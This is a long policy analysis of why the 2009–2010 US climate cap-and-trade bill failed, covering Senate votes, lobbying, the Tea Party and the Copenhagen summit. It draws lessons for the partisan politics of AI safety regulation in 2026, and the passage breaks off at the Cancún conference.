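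The Senate had voted on economy-wide caps three times before. In 2003 a bill from Joe Lieberman, then a Democrat, and the Republican John McCain lost by 43 votes to 55. Six Republicans supported it, and ten Democrats from states that depended on carbon fuels opposed it. A revised version lost by 38 to 60 in 2005. In 2008 a bill from Lieberman and another Republican, John Warner, got 48 votes to 36 but needed 60 to go forward. Its supporters said that at least six absent senators would have joined them if the vote had been close, a claim Skocpol calls "whistling in the dark". Six more votes would have brought the total to only 54.

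Democratic gains in the 2008 elections made 60 votes look attainable. But the sponsors knew that some Democrats from coal and oil states would never vote for a cap, and that they would need a Republican to replace each one. After the Republican Scott Brown won the late Edward Kennedy's Massachusetts seat in January 2010, Democrats and their independent allies held 59 seats. If ten Democrats had opposed the bill that year, as ten did in 2003, it would have started with 49 votes and needed eleven Republicans, nearly twice as many as had ever voted for McCain's version.

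McCain was no longer available. He had missed the 2008 vote while campaigning for president, and in 2010 he faced a primary challenge from a radio host aligned with the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began early in Obama's presidency. During the summer recess of 2009, Tea Party members had filled town hall meetings to denounce Democrats who had voted for Waxman-Markey, and the bill's supporters had organised very little in response.

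The last serious attempt came from Senators John Kerry (a Democrat), Lindsey Graham (a Republican) and Lieberman (by then an independent). They spent months on a bill that combined limits on emissions with support for nuclear power and more offshore drilling, as The Week's *How Washington politics killed the climate bill* describes. On 20 April 2010, shortly before they planned to present it, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Graham left the talks around the same time, citing the Democrats' handling of immigration, which Skocpol regards as a pretext. An Associated Press report on *As the World Burns* (Lizza 2010), the best-known account of the talks, notes that the spill might have strengthened the case for cleaner energy. But the bill also expanded drilling, a provision the senators had included to attract votes and that lost them votes after the spill.

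Other senators proposed either a cap on electric utilities alone or a carbon charge with the proceeds returned to citizens. Neither plan had an organised campaign behind it. No Republican would support any version, and in July Reid gave up trying to pass one.

Lizza's subtitle describes this as the Senate and White House missing "their best chance to deal with climate change". It may have been their best chance and still not a good one, because Graham was only one vote and there is little sign that the ten or so other Republicans the bill needed would have followed him.

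### The recession, the president and the Senate's rules

Environmentalists in Washington most often gave Skocpol two explanations for the bill's failure. Some said the recession had made a carbon cap impossible. More of them said, with more feeling, that Obama could have passed it if he had put it ahead of health reform. She noticed that these explanations contradict each other, since the first implies that nobody should have tried in 2009 and the second that nearly everything needed to succeed was in place.

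Her reply to the recession argument is that health reform went through the same recession and became law in March 2010. This shows that large laws could still pass, but not that the recession did no harm to cap-and-trade. Health reform got exactly the 60 Senate votes it needed, so a bill with slightly less support would have failed, and a bill that raises energy prices is particularly hard to defend when people are losing their jobs. Still, the clearest loss of support after 2008 was among Republicans, who had more immediate reasons to withdraw it than the unemployment rate. Their leaders had decided to oppose nearly everything Obama proposed, and their primary voters were punishing compromise.

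Skocpol and the circle around the bill's two sponsors disagree about Obama's priorities. Markey said in *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* (Reilly and Bogardus, 2016) that his side had finished its work in June 2009 and was "ready to go", but that the health debate then took away its momentum. Skocpol argues that the climate bill moved faster than health reform during 2009, and that Obama lobbied for House votes on it months before he did the same for health reform. His staff kept him out of the bargaining over both bills until a majority was close. When climate advocates asked for more of his time, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans". It is hard to see what Obama could have offered those Republican senators that Krupp and Kerry had not.

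Joe Romm, a climate blogger at the Center for American Progress, insisted that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama should have forced it through by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Skocpol, citing an insider who had written to her, replied in Grist that more than two dozen Democrats had joined Republicans in April 2009 in voting to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. These Democrats had good reason to like the 60-vote threshold, because it spared them a choice between their party and their state's coal industry.

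That fact also complicates the explanation the journalist David Roberts gave in Grist (2010), a few months after the bill died. He thought the main lesson was how dysfunctional the Senate had become, and that environmentalists had not been fools to try. The 60-vote rule made the task much harder, but it survived partly because senators whose votes the bill needed wanted to keep it, so the regional split among Democrats helped preserve it.

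### What lobbying did

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman-Markey, about 14% of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) tries to measure how much this lobbying changed the bill's chances.

Meng and Rode first had to work out which firms stood to gain or lose, and they didn't want to rely on what the firms said. They used a market where people bet on whether a US cap would pass, since the price of the bet gave a running estimate of the odds. They compared changes in that price with changes in each firm's share price. If a firm's shares fell by 1% whenever the odds of passage rose by ten percentage points, for example, investors apparently expected the law to cost the firm about 10% of its value. Meng and Rode then matched these estimates with federal lobbying records and found that the more a firm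 stood to gain or lose, the more it spent on lobbying.

Finally, they fitted a model in which each side's spending shifts the bill's odds. Each dollar spent by expected losers, which included Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, had more effect than a dollar spent by expected winners such as General Electric. The expected winners spent more, according to a University of Chicago summary of the work. In the model, the bill had a 55% chance of becoming law without any lobbying and a 42% chance with lobbying on both sides.

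The same university summary and Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, give the drop in probability due to lobbying as "13 percent". The paper's abstract correctly gives it as 13 percentage points; in percentage terms, a fall from 55% to 42% is nearly a quarter. Multiplying the 13-point drop by an earlier estimate of the worldwide damage from losing the bill, $467 billion in 2018 dollars, gives the study's other headline figure, an expected cost of about $60 billion.

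The 13-point estimate depends on the model and on bettors knowing the Senate well. A 42% chance of passage is hard to reconcile with Skocpol's view that no version of the bill ever came close to 60 votes. If bettors were too optimistic, the study may overstate how much lobbying reduced the bill's chances. The estimate could also be too low because, as Meng wrote in *Learning from past climate policy failures*, it covers lobbying by publicly listed firms. It therefore omits private companies such as Koch Industries, whose owners financed much of the organised opposition, as well as the advertising and the town hall protests. By the study's own figures, the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying.

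Meng and Rode suggest that a future bill should give more free allowances to the firms that would lose most, to weaken their opposition. In their simulations, this works better than spreading the same allowances evenly. But Waxman and Markey had tried something similar, and Markey complained that the coal industry had turned down billions of dollars for carbon capture. Greg Dotson, a former congressional aide, told Reilly and Bogardus that the bill's backers had assumed Republicans would follow business. The backers won a good deal of business support, including from oil and chemical companies, but it "did not translate to broad Republican support". Meng and Rode's model of firms competing for influence cannot account for politicians who fear their primary voters more than their donors.

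### The comparison with health reform

Skocpol's own explanation starts with how the health and climate campaigns prepared. Health reformers planned to avoid the mistakes behind their heavy defeat in 1994, while climate reformers planned to repeat the success of the 1990 acid rain law.

From early 2008, unions, consumer groups and community organisations built a coalition called Health Care for America Now (HCAN), with partners in dozens of states. It raised $47 million over two years, including $27 million from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. Each member of the steering committee had to assign two staff to the campaign and contribute at least half a million dollars in money or other resources. HCAN's main demand was a public insurance plan that would compete with private ones. It failed to win that plan and dropped the demand in the final weeks, but kept campaigning for the bill.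 After Brown's victory in January 2010, its local groups kept pressing House Democrats to pass it.

Climate groups had far more money, and most of the new funding went to expert staff, bargaining in Washington and advertising. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had roughly $80–100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, the campaign for the Senate fight, started only after the House voted. It sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on mass advertising with the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Just before the House vote, 24% of respondents in a national poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

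Another weakness of USCAP was that its companies risked less than its environmental groups. The companies could help write the bill while belonging to trade associations that fought it, so they were protected whether or not it passed. The environmental groups would have wrecked the partnership on which their whole plan depended if they had pushed publicly for a tougher bill, so they kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets. When their business partners failed to produce Republican votes, the groups had no other strategy.

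It is unclear how much of the difference in outcome HCAN explains. The people Skocpol interviewed in Washington dismissed its role, and she argues only that they "probably" owed it part of their victory. The order of events also favoured health reform. The Senate had passed its health bill on Christmas Eve 2009, while Democrats still had 60 votes. After Brown's election, the House could accept that bill and both chambers could amend it through reconciliation. The climate bill had not passed the Senate and still needed 60 votes, which local pressure on House Democrats could not supply.

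HCAN also pressed Democrats, whose votes were enough to pass health reform. A similar climate coalition would have had to win over Democrats from coal states or Republicans who feared the Tea Party. Skocpol concedes that the 60-vote rule and the Democrats' regional divisions made the failure "quite unsurprising". USCAP's reliance on insiders explains very well why it misjudged the Republicans and why its campaign collapsed so completely. It explains the shortage of votes less well, since nobody has described a campaign that would have won enough of them by July 2010.

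Environmental groups drew different lessons from the defeat. Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, which belonged to USCAP, blamed Republican obstruction and Obama, and thought the coalition should have included more businesses. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund suggested that a sound plan sometimes fails because it is poorly executed. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org had distrusted the bargain with industry from the beginning, and after the defeat many on that side wanted to confront the companies directly. Skocpol remarked that each group had concluded that its own preferred approach should be expanded.

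Roberts enjoyed that remark, but pointed out in Grist that she was as vulnerable to the temptation as anyone. He agreed with most of her report. Environmentalists had mistaken polls for constituencies, he wrote, and a passionate minority will beat broad but shallow support. But he thought she exaggerated how foolish they had been, because in 2006 and 2007 plenty of informed people expected politics to become more moderate. He also warned against treating the result as inevitable, arguing that without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's strategy. That seems too confident about the recession, for the reasons above. He may well be right about the filibuster, though the Democrats' vote of April 2009 suggests how hard it would have been to remove.

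### Experts or a movement for AI safety

People who want binding rules on frontier AI are now having much the same argument. For years they relied mainly on research and on private access to officials and company leaders. After California's governor vetoed a fairly modest safety bill in 2024 and the federal government lost interest in 2025, more of them began to think they needed public pressure.

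They also face an industry that has begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. By the spring of 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. These sums are smaller than the $700 million that companies spent lobbying on Waxman-Markey, but the two are not really comparable, because lobbyists try to persuade legislators, while campaign money can help replace them. Republicans who abandoned the carbon cap in 2010 were responding largely to the threat of being replaced.

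The balance of interests may also be worse for AI safety than it was for climate. General Electric and other firms expected to profit from a carbon cap, and together they outspent the firms that expected to lose from it. A law that required safety tests for frontier models would create some business for auditors, but probably no industry of comparable size would profit from it. And a developer that signs a voluntary pact, such as the White House accord of September 2026, can still oppose a binding law, just as USCAP's companies could support a cap in some settings and fight it in others.

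In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the commentator Anton Leicht argues against building a mass movement for AI safety. He wrote it shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book meant to alarm general readers. Leicht thinks useful AI policy changes too quickly for a mass movement to follow. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would now be demanding something unworkable, and its members might treat any revision as a betrayal. They would also see no sign of progress, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seatbelts to speed limits. Leicht expects that more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to technology companies,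 would then take over the movement.

He also thinks advocates would damage what they already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Leicht attributes this partly to senators' belief that the public opposition was genuine. If well-funded safety groups had organised it, supporters of the ban could have called it artificial. Extreme statements by activists would also hurt the experts, because activists and experts often share funders. He prefers narrow organisations that speak for particular groups, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material.

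In Transformer's article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes the opposite case. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organised will shape the result. Safety advocates alone are a small constituency. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. On this view, advocates need allies who care about jobs, children, surveillance or data centers, and should accept that those subjects will often come first.

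Some later events support Leicht's fear of association. In April 2026 a man who had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group, was arrested over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with its new director of public engagement after about two weeks, when recordings surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the words. Transformer's article plausibly argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, but an expert group can still lose its access because of a single incident.

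The climate episode gives less support to Leicht's worry about artificial movements. Billionaire-funded groups openly helped the Tea Party, but Republican senators still feared it because its voters turned out in primaries. HCAN got more than half its money from one foundation. Politicians seem to care more about whether people will vote than about who paid to organise them. The 99 votes against the ban on state laws are limited evidence that unorganised support is enough, because those senators were removing a proposal, and blocking something in Congress is much easier than collecting 60 votes for a new law.

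HCAN's experience also suggests an answer to his point about changing demands. It gave up its central demand within weeks and held together, probably because it was a coalition of established organisations with staff and written commitments, and its members wanted a law more than any one clause. Individual supporters could not have done that so easily. Leicht's narrow groups could form such a coalition, though he doesn't propose this. They would have to agree in advance on what they could all accept, including which safety provisions to keep when the bargaining gets difficult.

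Coalitions take time to organise. Health Care for America Now (HCAN) was organising about a year before Obama took office and two years before the votes that mattered most, whereas Clean Energy Works began only after the House had voted on cap-and-trade. The Congress that Democrats won in November 2026 meets in January 2027, so a coalition that starts organising then will be behind HCAN's schedule.

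## Whether the defeat made climate a partisan issue

Skocpol called the collapse of 2010 a watershed because she doubted that climate reformers could come back later with much the same bill and allies, as groups that lose a vote in Congress often can. In her view, the failure partly reflected an existing imbalance of power and partly made it worse, because the campaign provoked its opponents and left them better organised for later fights.

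Anyone considering promoting a difficult bill needs to know how much weight to give each half of that claim. If the campaign for cap-and-trade turned Republicans against climate policy, its supporters might have done better to wait, and a failed attempt can be worse than none. If Republicans had already turned against it, the attempt did little harm beyond the money and effort spent.

### How the Tea Party enforced opposition

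Cap-and-trade did not create the Tea Party. The movement took off in February 2009, four months before the House voted on Waxman-Markey, after the television commentator Rick Santelli attacked a plan to help homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth. Skocpol and her co-author Vanessa Williamson interviewed local activists and counted about 900 groups. They found that opposing action on global warming was a top concern for both ordinary members and the wealthy organisations that encouraged them, such as Americans for Prosperity.

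The Tea Party protests at town halls in summer 2009 targeted Democrats but did not stop Congress from working on health or climate. The movement had more effect on Republicans, mainly through the 2010 primaries, in which its members voted reliably and national groups paid for advertising. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for Waxman-Markey, was the strong favourite for an open Senate seat until he lost the nomination to Christine O'Donnell, a marginal candidate with Tea Party support. She then lost the general election. Other Republicans could see that Tea Party voters would reject a strong candidate even if it meant losing a likely seat.

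Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman, also lost his primary that year, and accounts of the climate fight often mention him alongside Castle. His defeat is weaker evidence about cap-and-trade. He favoured a carbon tax but had voted against Waxman-Markey, so voters cannot have been punishing him for supporting the bill.

Other Republicans changed their positions without losing anything. Fred Upton of Michigan had long been a moderate on the environment and had said climate change was a serious problem. To stay in line for the chairmanship of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, he renounced those statements and joined Americans for Prosperity in lawsuits to stop the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases. Nineteen of the twenty serious Republican challengers for Senate seats in 2010 said climate science was inconclusive or wrong.

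Republican leaders in Congress had their own reason to refuse cooperation from early 2009. They expected Democrats to get the credit if Obama's policies worked, and hoped to gain seats if the policies failed. But leaders rarely get every member to follow such a plan, especially in the Senate, and Skocpol thinks these leaders might not have managed it without the Tea Party. The movement therefore explains why Republican opposition became unanimous much better than it explains why most Republicans were opposed in the first place.

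### Voting scores before 2009

The League of Conservation Voters picks important environmental votes in Congress each year and scores every member from 0 to 100 by how often they vote for the League's position. Skocpol averaged these scores by party across both chambers. The table shows how many points higher the Democratic average was than the Republican average.

| Year | Gap between the parties, in points |
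|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |

The gap grew by 44.5 points between 1990 and 2010, and more than three quarters of that growth came before 2000. On this measure, the fight over Waxman-Markey can account for only part of the last ten points.

The scores are imperfect evidence. The League chooses new votes to score every year, and from the 1990s it included more on climate and fuel economy, so some of the widening may come from the change in votes scored. By the mid-2000s, Republicans were already voting against the League's position close to 90% of the time, so their average could hardly fall much further even if they became more hostile.

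More importantly, a climate bill depended on a few unusual Republicans. By 2010 the support of the six Republican senators who had voted for a cap in 2003 was gone. A loss that small barely changes a party's average, but it can decide whether a bill has any chance of reaching 60 votes.

John McCain was the most important of the six, and he had begun to retreat on climate before Obama took office. His League scores from 2007 to 2009 were lower than those of the Republican leaders. The scores exaggerate the change, because the League generally counts a missed vote as a vote against its position, and McCain missed many while running for president. But he also stopped sponsoring climate bills, and in 2008 he chose as his running mate Sarah Palin, who doubted climate science and campaigned for more drilling. His rivals for the nomination had attacked him for his remaining support for a cap. Republican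 politicians therefore had reason to fear their primary voters on climate at least a year before the Tea Party existed.

Ordinary Republican voters had not driven the partisan split in Congress. From 1973 to 2006, pollsters regularly asked Americans whether the country spent too little on protecting the environment. From the mid-1990s, Democrats were about ten to fifteen percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that it did, a much smaller gap than the one in Congress. Between 2002 and 2006, support for spending rose among voters in both parties.

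Skocpol attributes the shift among politicians to lobbying by carbon-intensive industries, to anti-tax groups that punished any compromise, and to conservative think tanks. She cites a count by the social scientists Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems. All but eleven had links to conservative think tanks, and the number published rose steeply in the 1990s. She concedes that this does not prove the books changed any votes. They do indicate how much organised effort was going into the opposition well before anyone drafted Waxman-Markey.

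### Two earlier defeats

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, examined the same history for lessons other movements could use. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, a summary of his conclusions, identifies two earlier failures as the important ones. In 1993, President Clinton proposed the BTU tax, a tax on the energy content of fuels, and in 1997 his administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Heninger thinks both had serious flaws. The tax applied to energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries, and the whole Senate had already rejected the treaty.

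Heninger dates the damage more than a decade earlier, but he agrees with Skocpol that losing can strengthen the other side. He notes that Newt Gingrich's Republicans opposed the energy tax on their way to winning the House in 1994, and that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted scepticism about climate change. The think tank finding is compatible with the count of books, because that count covers every kind of environmental scepticism. It suggests that much of the organised opposition on climate came after the tax failed, as one would expect if the defeat had encouraged it.

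But the Republicans of 1994 also campaigned against Clinton's health plan, his other tax increases and his gun laws, and the parties moved apart on most of these subjects, so the wider voting gap is poor evidence for the effect of one tax. Kyoto is an even less convincing cause of a partisan split, because every senator who voted, Democrat or Republican, rejected its terms. Heninger himself warns against learning too much from a single case.

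Tracking individual members of Congress year by year would give better evidence. If defeats harden a party's position, Republicans who served throughout should have shifted soon after 1993, 1997 and 2010, and more on climate than on taxes or guns. If the change came mainly from new members replacing old ones, the elections mattered more than the bills. Researchers could measure the Tea Party's effect by comparing districts where rain kept people away from early rallies with similar districts that had good weather. The weather is unrelated to a district's politics, so any later difference in how the representatives voted would probably be due to the rallies.

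Health reform is a rougher comparison. Republicans opposed it as solidly as they opposed cap-and-trade, and its passage evidently did not soften their opposition, so the defeat of cap-and-trade was probably not what hardened them against climate policy. Several bills to cap emissions had failed in the Senate between 2003 and 2008 without provoking protests like those of 2009. Those bills had Republican co-sponsors, whereas Waxman-Markey, health reform and the energy tax of 1993 were all priorities of a Democratic president.

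Most likely, climate was already a partisan issue in Congress by 2000, and the fight of 2009 and 2010 removed most of the Republicans who might still have bargained. Losing them hurt climate policy, though the Tea Party might have driven some of them out anyway over health reform or the bank bailouts. The greater danger for a reform movement seems to be letting its cause become one party's project. Defeat then makes matters worse, because the movement has provoked a backlash without getting a law passed.

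### Heninger's advice to AI safety advocates

In 2024 Heninger compared the AI safety movement to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate activism in the 1980s, because it was young and most of the public had not made up its mind. He thought partisanship was avoidable, since environmentalism had been bipartisan in the United States in the 1980s and still was in some European and East Asian democracies.

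Heninger mainly recommends finding allies in both parties, including congressional staff and analysts at conservative and liberal think tanks. He thinks advocates should keep doing this even after an issue starts to divide the parties, because the division can always get worse. He suggests that Al Gore might have made *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by working on it with a Republican such as McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. He also advises against taking positions on unrelated controversies and against proposing flawed legislation that then fails to pass.

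The last piece of advice is hard to follow, because people rarely know in advance which bills will lose. Bettors had given the carbon cap a fair chance. It would be easier to insist on a Republican co-sponsor, and the climate record offers some support for that rule.

Avoiding other controversies also conflicts with the view of Alex McCoy and others that AI safety needs allies who care more about jobs, children or data centers. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Heninger's examples of what to avoid are abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, on which the parties have long-established positions. Children's use of chatbots isn't clearly associated with either party, so an alliance over that would probably drive fewer people away.

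Some people who work on AI risk think the damage had already begun by the time he wrote. They say Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047 led Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic attempt to regulate a promising industry. The 2024 Republican platform did promise to repeal the order. Critics of the California bill add that it made the problem look ordinary, because it imposed modest duties and did not say plainly that its purpose was to prevent human extinction. They think Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance responded to it as they would to any regulation of a technology company. Defenders of the bill reply that a stricter version would have been easier to attack, and that nobody can name an opponent it would have won over.

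There is little evidence of a partisan backlash against these two measures. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 along with dozens of others on unrelated subjects, so the revocation is weak evidence of how Republicans felt about AI. The most damaging opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi spoke out against it, and Newsom vetoed it.

### What voters thought in late 2026

Several polls from the autumn of 2026 broke down opinion on AI by party. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters online in mid-September whether they prioritized safety or innovation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, asked whether people wanted more regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported a University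 of Southern California survey that asked 2,980 people whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*: safety comes first | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 56% |
| University of Southern California: government does too little | 86% | 68% | 72% |

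Majorities of Republicans favoured more caution in all three. But the gaps between Democrats and Republicans, from 7 to 18 points, are about as large as their gap on environmental spending from the mid-1990s to 2006. For much of that time, Republicans in Congress voted against nearly every environmental measure. Agreement among voters did not keep climate policy bipartisan, and there is no obvious reason it would do so for AI.

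It is more informative that Republicans had not followed their president on AI. In the September poll, 77% of them approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure. Polls also disagreed about which party voters trusted on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena survey. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Voters do not seem to have settled on which party they trust more on the issue.

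Competition with China could divide voters over AI regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. They were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. General questions about regulation leave out this tradeoff, so the answers probably overstate how much regulation Republicans would accept.

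### What politicians did

On 14 September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly of existential risk, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as recasting the debate over AI safety in personal terms. If AI had been as partisan as climate was in 2010, Republicans in Congress would have agreed with him or kept quiet.

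Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America", and Senator John Kennedy worried about AI systems that "no longer work for us". House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president was only rejecting predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years.

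A dozen or so Republicans is a small share of the roughly 270 in Congress, and talking to a reporter is easier than casting a vote. One of the most outspoken, Senator Thom Tillis, was retiring and so did not risk losing a primary. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that other Republicans dismissed the warnings as an attempt by AI companies to make money.

Several Republicans had put their names to bills, however, which commits them further than an interview does. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists three with sponsors from both parties:

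- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI systems.
- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", as Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) puts it.
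- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, promoted a broader measure called the Frontier Act.

None of the bills had become law by the midterms. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill to require an emergency shutdown mechanism in September (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Republican senators had opposed the industry in the 99–1 vote of 2025, but only to protect state AI laws.

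Republican politicians also faced different pressure from voters than in 2010, when the voters they feared most wanted less regulation. In September 2026, 47% of Republicans opposed data centers, according to polling cited in Stan's *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong Trump supporter in a close race for re-election, reversed his position on data centers and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits, according to a photo caption in Leubsdorf's *Trump's adamant AI stance* (2026). Even if these voters care little about frontier AI, they are less likely to punish a politician for being hard on AI companies.

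### After the midterms

At the end of 2026, AI was not yet as partisan an issue as climate was in 2010, since Republicans in Congress were sponsoring safety bills and openly contradicting their own president. AI was closer to where climate was in 2003, when McCain and a few other Republican senators still backed a cap. That is only mildly encouraging, since all of that support was gone by 2010.

The Democratic victory in November could speed up the same change. Democrats will control which bills reach the floor from January 2027, and Senate Democrats were already debating how to pass safeguards quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). But Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who favoured compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules, and reported that a leading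 House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft.

Bernie Sanders's bill, the most sweeping, would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It looks like the sort of proposal Heninger warns against, but a bill that never reaches a vote probably does little harm, because no wavering member has to defend having supported it. The risk would be much greater if Democratic leaders made it their main AI bill and forced a vote they expected to lose.

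Before the election, Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. But Republicans have a reason to cooperate that they lacked in 2009. Obama would have gotten any credit for a climate law, whereas a Republican president would sign an AI law passed in 2027 and could claim it as his own. Trump also presided over the White House accord with the AI companies two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, so his position may be less fixed than it sounds. Democrats would then have to decide whether they wanted a law enough to share the credit with him.

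## From Copenhagen to Paris: what a failed summit left behind

President Obama went to the Copenhagen summit in December 2009 with a climate bill that had passed the House but not the Senate. The summit ended without a treaty, and many who had worked for one considered it a disaster. Yet governments based the 2015 Paris Agreement largely on what a few leaders had improvised on the summit's last day. International climate policy therefore recovered years before American climate legislation did, though in a weaker form than its supporters had wanted.

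### What Copenhagen was meant to settle

Nearly every country belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty whose members meet each year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added binding emission limits, but only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. The first limits expired in 2012. According to *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, the goal for Copenhagen was a legally binding treaty for 2013 to 2020 that would cover emission cuts, adaptation, finance and technology.

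More than 100 heads of state or government came to Copenhagen, which raised the public's hopes. But the negotiators had made so little progress beforehand that a full legal agreement was already unrealistic, as the international lawyer Bodansky wrote two months after the summit in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (2010). Instead, about 25 leaders and heads of delegations, including those of all the major economies, negotiated a short political document.

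In this accord they recognised the need to keep warming to no more than 2°C, the first time a climate agreement had set a numerical long-term goal. Each developed country would choose its own target, base year and accounting rules. Developing countries would list the actions they planned and report on them every two years. Other governments could verify only the actions that foreign money supported. For the rest, they had only "international consultations and analysis". The developed countries promised close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources.

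The full conference did not adopt the accord. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua led a small group of objectors, who called the leaders' private negotiation a "coup d'état" against the United Nations. After an all-night session, the delegates agreed only to "take note" of the accord. The decision in UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) is one sentence long, and the advance text of the accord has a placeholder instead of the participating countries' names. Governments that wanted to join had to write in afterwards. By 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries that together produced over 80% of the world's emissions had submitted plans, asked to join, or both.

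### Why there was no treaty

One obstacle at Copenhagen was that the United States had not passed a climate law. It offered to cut emissions to about 17% below the 2005 level by 2020, the same target as in Waxman-Markey, but said the offer depended on Congress passing the legislation. Other governments remembered that the Clinton administration had agreed to Kyoto without the Senate's support, and they had little reason to make expensive promises in return for another offer the Senate might not support.

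China and India also refused binding caps. Both emitted far less per person than the United States, and Kyoto had put no limits on them. China offered instead to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Total emissions can still grow under such a target. An economy that grows by 8% a year for fifteen years roughly triples in size, so even with a 45% reduction per unit of output it would emit about 75% more than at the start. The lack of binding caps on China and India gave American senators from industrial states a reason to vote against a cap at home, and the American refusal in turn gave China and India a reason to keep refusing.

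The third obstacle was the need for consensus. The convention's members have never agreed on a rule for voting, so a handful of governments can block a decision. Harvard Project on Climate Agreements' *The International Climate Change Regime* argued that the UN talks had more fundamental problems that would last, and rejected the popular explanation that Copenhagen failed because the Danish hosts chaired it badly. That judgment has held up well. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes how, in Antalya in November 2026, a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels and a larger group then refused a text without it. The conference ended without an overall agreement.

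A US climate law would have removed only the first of these obstacles. It might have produced a stronger accord, with a firmer American target and more pressure on China, but probably not a treaty with binding caps for every country.

### Cancún, Durban and Paris

At the 2010 conference in Cancún, governments turned most of the accord into formal decisions, including the 2°C limit, the national pledges and a new climate fund. Only Bolivia objected. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who chaired the conference, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the decisions adopted.

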